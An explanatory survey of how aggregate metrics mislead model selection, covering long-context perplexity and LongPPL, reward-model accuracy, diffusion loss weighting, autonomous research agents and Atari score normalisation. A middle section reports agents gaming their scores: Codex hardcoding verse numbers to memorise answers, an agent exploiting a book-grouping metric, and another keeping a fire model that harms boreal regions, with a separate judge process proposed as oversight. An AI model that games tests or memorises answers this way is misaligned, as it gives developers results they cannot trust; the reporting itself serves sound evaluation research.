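According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), lower perplexity on short texts consistently predicts better performance on short tasks, but the link is much weaker for long ones. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three models that can read more than 100,000 tokens at once. They measured average loss on 50 books, in 76,000-token chunks, then tested the models on long-document tasks. They also measured the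 loss of LLaMA2, an older model, letting it see only the last 4,000 tokens.

| | YaRN | LongLoRA | Yi | LLaMA2 (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on books | 1.878 | 2.002 | 2.069 | 1.935 |
| Meeting summaries (Rouge-L) | 19.8 | 21.5 | 20.5 | – |
| Questions about stories (F1) | 16.8 | 18.4 | 14.5 | – |
| Finding one line among 3,200 | 6.5% | 48.5% | 38% | – |

A developer choosing by average loss would pick YaRN, which almost always failed to find the line. LongLoRA did best on all three tasks. LLaMA2 had a lower loss than LongLoRA and Yi even though it could not process most of the text, but the method of calculation gave it a slight advantage. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but average loss clearly ranks YaRN and LongLoRA in the wrong order for these tasks.

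The same group's *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) helps explain this. On six books, increasing the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered YaRN's average loss by 0.085 and LongLoRA's by 0.108. But with 2,000 tokens, YaRN's loss was already 0.140 lower than LongLoRA's because it predicted better from nearby text. LongLoRA's entire gain from the distant text was too small to close that gap.

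Distant text affects many tokens, however. Each time the researchers doubled the context, between 40% and 55% of tokens became easier to predict and between 35% and 46% became harder. Predictions improved most for nouns, adjectives and the first pieces of words. The models also became more confident with more context, even about tokens they predicted wrongly, so part of the fall in average loss may not reflect better use of the text.

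### Scoring only the tokens that need long context

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) tested whether the averaging was the problem, using a retrieval task where it was known which tokens contained the answer. Perplexity on the answer tokens closely tracked a model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it.

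Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the researchers used a second language model to find the tokens that matter. Their score, LongPPL, works as follows:

1. A strong reference model reads a long document and gives each token a probability based on all the earlier text.
2. The reference model gives each token a second probability based on only the previous 4,096 tokens.
3. A token counts as a key token if the full text raises its log probability by more than 2, which makes it at least 7.4 times as likely, and if its log probability with the full text is above −2, a probability of about 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text.
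4. The candidate model reads the full document, and its LongPPL is its perplexity on the key tokens alone.

On the retrieval task, the two conditions together separated answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

Key tokens can be very rare. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to government reports and found an average of 78 key tokens in documents of about 13,300 tokens, or one for every 170 others. At that frequency, candidate P could make every key token 2.7 times as likely as candidate Q does and still have the worse average loss, if Q makes the other tokens just 0.6% more likely than P does.

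Fang and colleagues calculated each score for a range of models on 50 government reports and compared the scores with the models' results on three long-context benchmarks. LongBench covers realistic tasks such as summarising, LongEval tests whether models can retrieve single lines, and RULER consists of artificial tasks. A good score should have a correlation near −1 with the benchmark results, because models with lower perplexity should do better.

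| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity with moderate extra weight on key tokens | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

On two of the benchmarks, models with lower plain perplexity tended to do slightly worse. The middle row comes from a version that kept every token but gave those helped by long context up to five times the normal weight. This version did much worse than LongPPL, probably because there were so many other tokens that they still dominated the score.

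LongPPL depends on a reference model to select the tokens that count. Llama-3.1-8B worked as well in this role as the 72-billion-parameter model used for the table. But when each candidate served as its own reference, the score no longer separated good long-context models from bad ones. The thresholds also matter somewhat. Lowering the first from 2 to 1 weakened the correlation with RULER from −0.84 to −0.69.

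### Seven designs with nearly the same loss

In a standard language model, every token can draw on all the earlier ones. This is called full attention, and it takes a lot of computation for long texts. Hybrid designs replace some of the full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. Qiao and colleagues compared a full-attention model with six hybrids in which half of the layers were replaced this way. In three hybrids, the replacement layers could use only the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they compressed the earlier text into a summary of fixed size.

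The researchers trained models with between 15 and 104 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) and fitted curves to predict the results at 477 million. All seven designs had nearly the same predicted validation loss at every amount of training. Their LongPPL differed widely early in training, when the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst, but became similar with more training.

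The likely explanation is that a window of 2,048 tokens already holds most of the text that helps predict the next token. Retrieving anything from further back then improves predictions only a little, so the full-attention layers learn to do it late. Qiao and colleagues tracked the parts of the model responsible for retrieval and found that they developed more slowly with the largest window than in the other designs.

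The loss could hardly have revealed the difference in long-context ability, because the researchers measured it on web texts with a median length of 269 tokens. They did this to measure short-context and long-context ability separately. But a developer with a small training budget who used such a validation set to choose between the designs would be choosing almost at random for long documents. The choice would matter less with a large budget. The evidence for the largest size is limited, because the researchers trained only two of the seven designs at that size to check the curves.

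Nearly equal losses are not an inversion, but the study contains two clearer cases. In one, adding a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens to the smallest models lowered the final validation loss from 3.942 to 3.929 but worsened LongPPL from 11.01 to 11.36. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The other case is larger. Qiao and colleagues removed the information about token positions from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the 128-token window. This barely changed the validation loss. The table compares the modified hybrid with the full-attention model on 19 short-text benchmarks and on RULER, with texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

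| | Full attention | Modified hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Short-text average, 217 million parameters | 38.1 | 37.9 |
| RULER, 217 million parameters | 25.1 | 44.8 |
| Short-text average, 665 million parameters | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| RULER, 665 million parameters | 47.2 | 52.9 |

At the smaller size, a developer who chose the model with the better short-text average would gain 0.2 points on short texts but lose almost 20 on long ones. At the larger size, the modified hybrid was better on both kinds of text.

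### When plain perplexity predicts better

LongPPL is not a better score for every purpose. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which style of written reasoning makes the best training data for a language model. They wrote solutions to school mathematics problems in 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations and computer code, and trained a separate copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model on each style. They then checked whether the original model's perplexity on each set of solutions predicted the trained copy's accuracy.

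Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, where a positive value means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. The correlation for LongPPL was lower, at 0.60 when nearby text was defined as the last 64 tokens and 0.62 when it was defined as the last 256.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for a long-context correction to help. That can only be part of the reason, since 11 of the 14 styles averaged more than 64 tokens and eight averaged more than 256. The researchers also had a different purpose. They were ranking sets of training data for one model and needed to measure how familiar each whole solution was to that model, which depends on all the tokens.

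Plain perplexity was not reliable either. On a set of puzzles about patterns and shapes, its correlation with accuracy was −1, so it ranked the styles in exactly the wrong order, though there were only four to compare. When the researchers used the total loss over each mathematics solution instead of the average over its length, the correlation fell from 0.82 to −0.17, because the total favours short solutions.

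Models that generate speech have a related problem. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes replacements for perplexity averaged over all tokens. The new measures agreed better with human ratings of the speech and changed how the models compared with one another and with human speakers.

### Reward models and the best answers

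Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They commonly choose among reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

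Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, so it depends little on how well a reward model ranks the best answers against each other. If 10 of 100 answers to a question are excellent, only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 0.9%, consist of two excellent answers. A reward model X that orders these 45 pairs at random will have higher accuracy than a model Y that gets them all right if X does 0.6 percentage points better on the 4,005 pairs of ordinary answers and equally well on the 900 mixed pairs. In general, both answers come from the top 10% in about 1% of random pairs, and from the top 1% in about one pair in 10,000.

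Training gives those few answers far more importance. The language model usually trains to maximise

R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where R is the reward for answer y to question x, π is the probability that the language model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The second term penalises moving far from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution that maximises the average of this quantity is

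π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a β of 0.0001. If one answer's reward is 0.001 higher than another's, the optimal solution at that setting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000 in favour of the higher-reward answer. Training stops well short of this solution but moves towards it, so the language model increasingly writes answers that the reward model scores near the top of its range. This happens whether or not the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

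The validation pairs may contain no answers like these, because the answers in them usually come from the original language model, and the trained model writes differently. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that reward models were poorly calibrated at high rewards and attributed this to a lack of data in that range.

One remedy is to repeat the process, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest language model's answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. Much smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from its preferences, and a language model with 410 million parameters trained on their scores. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, the simulated judge compared the answers, and a new reward model learned from these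 comparisons.

Overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises without a matching gain in the judge's score, tended to decrease from round to round. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every variant. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far gave by far the best results.

This fits the idea that reward models need more weight on high-scoring answers, because each round adds pairs from the region the language model has reached. But part of the benefit probably came from having more data, since sampling from all the rounds while holding the total constant worked much less well than keeping all the data. The experiment was also about training reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about how to choose between finished ones.

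A developer could use the same idea for selection by measuring each candidate reward model's accuracy on answers from language models already trained against the candidates. These answers should come from training against all the candidates, because answers from training against only one would concentrate the test on that candidate's mistakes and make the others look better by comparison.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach badly

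Even perfect accuracy on every pair would not guarantee good training, because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. The direction in which training changes a language model is the gradient of its average reward, which equals

E[(R − R̄) × ∇log π]

where R̄ is the average reward for the model's current answers. The size of this gradient can be no larger than the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the typical size of ∇log π. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes, the language model has almost nothing to learn from, even if the tiny differences put the answers in exactly the right order.

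*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for this reason, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly, and a less accurate one whose scores vary more can do better. It also showed that a reward model that works well for one language model may give another model's answers almost identical scores. The best choice of reward model therefore depends partly on the language model it will train, which a fixed set of validation pairs cannot account for.

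### Image error and noise error

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes a real image x with random noise ε to produce

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The network sees z and t and tries to recover the image. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. The noise levels are the regimes here.

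A developer can measure the error in the predicted image or in the predicted noise. Either prediction determines the other, because a network that predicts the image x̂ has implicitly predicted the noise

ε̂ = (z − t·x̂)/(1 − t)

Subtracting the true noise, ε = (z − t·x)/(1 − t), gives ε̂ − ε = −t/(1 − t) × (x̂ − x), and squaring both sides gives

‖ε̂ − ε‖² = [t²/(1 − t)²] × ‖x̂ − x‖²

The factor t²/(1 − t)² is the signal-to-noise ratio. It is 100 when t is 10/11, where the input is mostly image, and 0.01 when t is 1/11, where it is mostly noise. If the developer measures an error in the image as an error in the noise, an image error of a given size therefore counts 10,000 times as much at t = 10/11 as at t = 1/11.

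This can reverse the order of two generators:

| | Generator P | Generator Q |
|---|---|---|
| Image error, little noise (t = 10/11) | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Image error, heavy noise (t = 1/11) | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Average image error | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Average noise error | 0.501 | 0.551 |

Q has about half of P's average image error, but P has the lower average noise error. A third common choice is to measure error in the velocity, x − ε. The squared velocity error is the squared image error multiplied by 1/(1 − t)², which is 121 at the first noise level and 1.21 at the second.

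### What is proved about the weights, and what is not

*Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (Kim, 2026) combines these conversions in one proposition. If the network's output stays the same, changing how the loss is measured only changes the weights on the noise levels. Every weight is positive, so an ideal network with unlimited capacity would learn the same predictions whatever the weights. The weights matter because a real network cannot be perfect at every noise level.

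Kim's account of which weights give the best pictures is a heuristic. It assumes that errors from each step add up in a simple way, that a network's accuracy at each noise level improves in proportion to the weight on that level, and that the quality of natural images depends mostly on the last steps, when little noise is left. Under these assumptions, the noise and velocity losses should produce better pictures than the image loss, which gives the last steps relatively little weight.

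Kim tested this by training networks with each loss and measuring the quality of their pictures by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, two sets of small photographs, for U-Nets (a standard type of image network) that predicted velocity.

| | Trained on image loss | Trained on noise loss | Trained on velocity loss |
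|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: validation image error (×100) | 5.392 | 5.356 | 5.359 |
| CIFAR-10: FID | 12.51 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Imagenette: validation image error (×100) | 4.763 | 4.649 | 4.630 |
| Imagenette: FID | 43.11 | 7.06 | 14.32 |

The weights used in training had a large effect on the pictures but hardly any on the average image error. On CIFAR-10, the error differed by less than 1% while FID differed by a factor of 11. Selecting the network with the lowest image error would have given the best pictures on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette it would have selected the network trained on the velocity loss, whose FID was twice that of the best network. FID is only a proxy for how good the pictures look, but the gaps are large.

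The predicted order does not always hold. It partly reversed on simple two-dimensional data, where no noise level matters much more than the others. It also failed on larger photographs from ImageNet with a network that compressed its input heavily. When that network predicted the image, the noise loss gave the worst FID, 36.8, compared with 23.9 for the image loss and 20.1 for the velocity loss, although all three versions had the same average image error, 0.023.

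Compression also limits what any choice of weights can achieve. Kim proves that if a network first reduces each patch of the image from D numbers to m, its squared error in predicting the noise must be at least D − m, because random noise has no pattern that fewer numbers could capture. In the ImageNet network, this minimum was 0.833 per number, and the measured error was 0.834. The networks that predicted noise had an FID of about 420 whichever loss they trained on.

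### When reweighting is not enough

Kim also used the velocity loss to train versions of the ImageNet network without the compression. The network that predicted the image had an average image error of 0.022 and an FID of 5.7, while the one that predicted velocity had an error of 0.026 and an FID of 140.6.

The average error ranked these two networks correctly but did not show how different their pictures were. The errors at individual noise levels did not show it either. At every level Kim measured, the velocity network's error, measured in velocity, was within 30% of the other network's, and with very little noise left (t = 0.95) it was lower, at 0.333 against 0.462. Kim does not settle what caused the gap in FID. Reweighting these errors could not have predicted the gap, so the problem may lie in using squared error at all.

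Differences between noise levels partly explain why the network that predicted noise had an FID of 330.6. With very heavy noise (t = 0.06), its error in the predicted noise was only 0.0016. But generating a picture requires the velocity, and converting the predicted noise to velocity multiplies the squared error by 1/t², or about 278. The resulting error of 0.443 was four times that of the network that predicted the image. A developer who looked only at the error in the noise would have seen the lowest error at the noise level where this network did worst relative to the one that predicted the image.

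A developer who cares about the finished pictures can compare pictures generated by each candidate. A rough comparison may be enough to rule out the worst candidates. Kim's main FID figures used 50,000 pictures per network. With only 4,000, the estimate for the network that predicted the image rose from 5.7 to 14.5, because small samples bias FID upwards. The network that predicted noise still scored far worse, at 333.

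## What happens when AI agents search for the highest score?

An AI agent that keeps editing a model to raise its validation score can improve the model's results on the most heavily weighted cases and worsen its results on the rest. In a case published in June 2026, an agent's top-scoring wildfire model did much worse in northern forests than an alternative with nearly the same score. Agents also overfit to the validation data. Holding back separate data can reveal this, but it cannot correct wrong weights.

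In an automated research loop, a language model edits a program, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score on held-out data improves. It can try almost 100 changes in eight hours.

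More trials mean more selection pressure, and small faults can also add up because the agent builds each new candidate on the last winner. Suppose regime A has 10% of the weight and regime B has 90%, and higher scores are better. A change that raises the score in B by 0.01 and lowers it in A by 0.05 raises the aggregate score by 0.004, so the agent keeps it. After ten such changes, the score has risen by 0.1 in B and fallen by 0.5 in A, and the aggregate has risen by 0.04.

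### Two versions of a fire model

Srinivasan and Paragiri gave an agent the fire component of the Ecosystem Demography model, which simulates vegetation around the world. The agent, an open-source system called Hermes running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had to improve the component's predictions of how much land burns. It had to write a single formula for the whole world, using only a fixed set of inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant productivity. It could not use latitude or longitude, named regions, or tables of local corrections.

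The starting model predicted too much burning in several regions where fires are rare. The obvious repair is to add a suppressor, a term that lowers the predicted burning under certain conditions. But the formula cannot refer to places, so the suppressor also lowers predictions wherever else those conditions occur, and they become too low in boreal forests that do burn. Srinivasan and Paragiri suggest that the allowed inputs may not contain enough information to tell the two kinds of region apart, because they leave out lightning, wind, land use and fires started by people.

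In the clearest run, the agent produced two candidates that used the same kind of mechanism, one tuned more aggressively than the other.

| | Aggressive version | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|
| Global score (higher is better) | 0.6774 | 0.6767 |
| Change in boreal score from the starting model | −0.086 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version lowered the scores of two boreal regions by about 0.10 and 0.07, while the gentler one changed both by no more than 0.006. Anyone selecting by the global score would still have picked the aggressive version.

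The global score is a mean over all regions, so the boreal loss has only a small effect on it. The aggressive version scores 0.082 below the gentler one in the boreal forests, but if those forests have a tenth of the weight, this lowers its global score by only 0.0082. It still finishes 0.0007 ahead globally, so it must have done better in the other regions, by an average of about 0.01 with these weights.

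Srinivasan and Paragiri consider a gap of 0.0007 to be within the noise, although they give no margins of error. A careful developer might therefore have called the result a tie and chosen on other grounds. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest would select the leader however small the gap.

### Review by a separate judge

Srinivasan and Paragiri's remedy is to take the final decision away from the agent that produced the candidates. A monitoring program launches the agent, waits for its complete results, and sends a summary to a judge that runs as a separate language model process. For each serious candidate, the summary must state which regions it helps, which it harms, and which of the allowed inputs distinguish the two. The judge then classifies the candidate, for example as one that wins on the score but fails the regional test. The monitoring program can reject a candidate the agent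 would have accepted, or restart a search the agent had ended.

In the run above, the judge rejected the aggressive version and the gentler one was accepted. In another run, the monitor made the agent continue after it had stopped, and the extra search ended with a decision to keep the original model. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that prompt instructions cannot do the same job, because an agent trying to raise a score is poorly positioned to notice that the score is wrong, and a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped. Without the monitor, an agent whose prompt already asked for regional checks found a useful mechanism but still made results worse in the boreal regions.

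The judge also ran on GPT-5.5, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent. A rule against lowering the boreal score by more than 0.05 would have led to the same choice, so the case is better evidence for checking regional results than for using a language model to check them. It is also only one run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often such a review would change the outcome.

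They also decided which regions mattered. The agent never saw how they grouped the regions, so it could not have tuned its formula to those groups, but someone who mainly wants fewer false predictions in low-fire regions might prefer the aggressive version. The judgement about which regions matter does not have to be precise, though, because the two global scores are so close that a small increase in the boreal weight, from 10% to 11% in the example above, reverses their order.

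### Metric fixation in a production loop

Chandran and colleagues ran research loops at Amazon for twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books. One system gives each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code form a broad group, and books that also share the second code form a narrower group within it. The main score was

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

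where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of the books within a group at the first three levels. The team had set these weights deliberately, giving the most to the broadest groups because books share a first code most often.

The agent found that it could raise the score by allowing more codes, since smaller groups contain more similar books. But the deeper levels broke up into groups of a single book, which made the hierarchy unusable, and the score did not account for this. Chandran and colleagues call this behavior metric fixation, meaning that the agent pursues the metric it was given without checking whether it is the right one.

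The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were. Three other practices helped somewhat: reporting several metrics to the agent, explaining in its instructions why each one mattered, and having people check the results between runs. But the agent still had a single target, which it never questioned. None of the 15 runs, with more than 150 trials, met the team's goals for similarity, genre purity and group size all at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the goals conflict, although the failure of one kind of search does not prove that. They added a processing step outside the model to handle the conflict.

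The score rose from 0.348 to 0.735. Later runs kept some early changes, including larger sets of codes, so part of this gain may come from the same shortcut.

The second system's only score was how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. Chandran and colleagues say that metric fixation cannot occur with a single measure. A single measure probably just makes it harder to notice. In this case, though, the agent noticed that the system left out about 83% of the catalogue because there was no data on which other books people bought with those titles. It added a way to place them using their text, which nobody had asked for and the score did not reward. The agent could see the gap because it had statistics about the data, which suggests that information beyond the score can change what an agent does.

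### When two cases decide the score

A score can also give too much weight to a rare kind of case. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that checks recitations of the Quran. Given a transcript, the software had to detect which verses the person recited, split the text by verse, and reject recordings that were not recitations. The score was the sum of the three error rates, so lower was better. Each agent had three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

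In the first study, the score came from the same recordings the agents were working on, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, where lower is better. Codex had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program, largely to memorise answers. Much of its lead also came from continuing for longer. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and at that point Codex's scores were still between 0.026 and 0.044.

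For the second study, the researchers held back a test set, removed the answers from the reports, told the agents about the test set, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, although the study cannot show which of the four changes was responsible. The average results on the test set were:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting and splitting verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
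| Full score, including failures to reject | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex was better at detecting and splitting verses, but Claude Code had the better full score because one Codex run failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The test set had 105 recitations and only two other recordings, so that single mistake added 0.5 to the run's score, where lower is better. Getting a recitation completely wrong added at most 2/105, or about 0.02, so each of the two other recordings had about 26 times the weight of a recitation.

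A large weight could be justified if accepting other speech as a recitation were a serious error, but two recordings are too few to measure how often it happens. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this a defect of their metric. It also exaggerates the new program's advantage over the software they were replacing, which had an error score of 0.760, compared with 0.079 for the best new program. One failure to reject accounts for 0.5 of the old software's score. Without that failure, the new program's error would be about a third of the old software's instead of about a tenth.

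### Ordinary overfitting

Codex's memorised answers are an extreme form of overfitting, but an agent can also overfit without seeing any answers. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that an AI model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent saw only its prediction error on six models, and the researchers tested each method on a seventh. Over the 34 methods the agent tried, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

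The agent had fitted the peculiarities of six models. That is enough to explain this result without wrong weights, since both errors measure the same thing. Using more models would probably have helped.

Six cases make a very small validation set, and agents often do not overfit larger ones. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested agents on eight machine-learning tasks with thousands of validation cases each in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). The agents saw scores but not the validation cases, and their results on new data kept pace with their validation results over up to several hundred attempts. They did about as well when told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far.

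Such limited feedback also restricts how far an agent can overfit. Bertran and colleagues prove that with 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the measured and true accuracy of every new best model differ by at most 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Overfitting became common when they gave agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the score above all else. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

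Bertran and colleagues could detect this by giving a second agent a short description of the winning strategy and no validation data. This agent failed to reproduce the validation results at each of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. The test would probably miss faults caused by wrong weights, because they can be easy to describe. For example, a second agent could reproduce much of the aggressive fire model from the instruction to suppress burning more strongly.

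### Separate data for the final choice

A common precaution against overfitting is to guide the search with one set of data and make the final choice with another. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) tried this with agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and ranked the results against the human entrants' results. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice. They scored every candidate on the same data and hid the labels in the last two sets from the agents.

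The whole procedure improved the agents' average percentile rank by 13 to 15 points after 24 hours and by 18 to 20 points after 72 hours, compared with letting them score themselves. The exact gain depends on which published figures are compared. Very little of it came from using separate data for the final choice, since choosing by the search data worked almost as well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents' problems came mainly from unreliable scoring, such as lucky data splits and bugs in the evaluation code, and much less from overfitting.

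The candidate chosen this way still ranked about 4 points below the one that did best on the test data. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the same gap in 24-hour searches and found that it was 1.9 points when an agent worked in one continuous session and 6.8 points when it made several independent attempts. Part of any such gap is luck, but they suggest that the independent attempts were also harder to compare because each one split the validation data differently.

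In 12-hour tests with independent attempts, the chosen candidate ranked 5.4 percentile points below the best one available. Hidden validation data reduced this gap to 4.5 points, but the margins of error were wide. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline reduced it to 2.0, but only because the best available candidate fell from the 68th percentile to the 63rd, while the chosen one fell from 62.6 to 61.2. Running three agents in parallel improved the best available candidate by 2.5 points and the chosen one by only 1.3, and both changes were within the margins of error.

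None of these gaps includes the harm done by wrong weights, because the "best" candidate is the one that scores best on the same metric. Randomly held-out data also keeps the same mix of cases. For the fire model, a second sample scored by the same global mean could at most have shown that the two versions were tied. A developer could have found the damage to the boreal forests only by scoring that sample by region or weighting the regions differently.

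## Does dividing by a baseline fix the weights?

Dividing each regime's result by a baseline removes differences in units, but it replaces one set of weights with another. Regimes where the baseline has a small error count for more, so the order of the candidates can depend on the choice of baseline. A geometric mean of the ratios avoids that dependence, and rankings need no baseline, but both still have implicit weights.

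### What the division does to the weights

Developers commonly normalise scores in one of three ways. They divide the mean squared error by the variance of the true values, or divide the error by the error of a simple method. For scores where higher is better, such as points in a game, they rescale so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

| Normalisation | Result in regime k | Weight on one unit of the raw result |
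|---|---|---|
| By target variance | Lₖ/σₖ² | wₖ/σₖ² |
| By a baseline's error | Lₖ/Bₖ | wₖ/Bₖ |
| Between random and human scores | (sₖ − rₖ)/(hₖ − rₖ) | wₖ/(hₖ − rₖ) |

Here σₖ² is the variance, Bₖ is the baseline's error, sₖ is the candidate's score, and rₖ and hₖ are the random and human scores. Only the division can change the candidates' order, because subtracting rₖ shifts all their aggregates equally. In each row, the aggregate is still a weighted sum of the raw results, with each original weight divided by a reference number.

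The new weights match the intended goal only if wₖ divided by the reference number is proportional to vₖ, the importance of a unit of error in regime k. There is no general reason to expect this when the reference number is the variance of the data or a person's skill at a game. For the electricity company whose costs were the same in village and city, dividing by the variance led to the wrong choice.

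Dividing by the variance compares a model with a constant forecast of the mean. This is reasonable for values that vary around a fixed level, but many time series drift. In a random walk, for example, each value equals the previous one plus random noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, a series of 600 steps has a variance of about 100 around its own mean. Repeating the last value gives a one-step squared error of 1, so this forecast seems to account for 99% of the variation. With 60 steps, the variance would be about 10 and the figure 90%, although the forecast is no worse. The difference in length changes the regime's weight by a factor of ten.

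*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that no method can truly beat repeating the last value on a random walk. A model's error divided by that forecast's error is more informative than the error alone, because a ratio near 1 shows that the model has learned nothing useful. Stock prices and wind speeds behave much like random walks, and good methods often improve on the repeated value by only a few per cent. But repeating the last value does badly on sales with a strong weekly pattern, and dividing by its large error would give those sales little weight, however much they matter.

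### How one game put an agent in the lead

Atari games show how much the reference score can matter. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) tested learning agents on 55 Atari 2600 games. Averaging the raw points would make little sense, because scores run from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*).

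Bellemare and colleagues first tried dividing by the score of an agent that acted at random. In Freeway that agent scored almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. In Asteroids no learning agent scored above 1 after the division.

They then rescaled each game's scores so that the lowest score among 37 simple agents became 0 and the highest became 1. Most of these simple agents repeated one action all or nearly all the time. On this scale, a learning agent called LSH had by far the highest average, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. The best simple agent scored 2 points in Zaxxon, while LSH scored 3,365, or about 1,700 after rescaling. Another learning agent, BASS, scored 2,069, or about 1,000 after rescaling.

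In game-by-game tests, however, LSH was significantly better than BASS in 17 games and significantly worse in 36. It also lost more games than it won against two of the other three learning agents.

A human reference score would have reduced the weight on Zaxxon by a factor of about 400, because a beginner scored 820 points there. Bellemare and colleagues published the beginner's scores for a few games, which allow a small comparison:

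| | Asterix | Seaquest | H.E.R.O. | Zaxxon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 288 | 108 | 712 | 0 | |
| Beginner's score | 620 | 156 | 6,087 | 820 | |
| BASS, rescaled | 1.7 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| LSH, rescaled | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

BASS now leads, but mainly because of Seaquest, where the beginner scored only 48 points more than random play. A point in Seaquest counts 112 times as much as a point in H.E.R.O. In Boxing, the beginner scored −2 and random play −1, so the divisor is negative and better agents get lower rescaled scores.

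### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Later Atari studies usually reported the mean or median human-normalised score over 57 games. *The Reactor* (Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) objects that the mean gives the most weight to games that computers play well and humans play badly. It finds that ten of the games, including Breakout and Video Pinball, can account for more than half of the variance between algorithms.

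The median has the opposite fault. With 57 games it is the 29th-highest score, so an agent could drop to zero in its 28 worst games without changing its median. When Gruslys and colleagues wrote, typical medians were between 1 (human level) and 2.5. Scoring 2,500 points instead of none in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game, therefore didn't change an agent's median, because both results were below human level. Fan adds that a developer can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle, even if the agent's mean is poor.

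Some researchers cap each game's score at 1, so that improvement beyond human level doesn't count. Fan reports that the agent Agent57 leads on capped scores, but MuZero has a higher mean and median when scores are uncapped. The ranking also depends on which human score is the reference. MuZero has a higher median than the agent GDI-H3 when the reference is an average human score, but a lower median when it is the human world record. Fan recommends using world records, though he helped develop GDI-H3.

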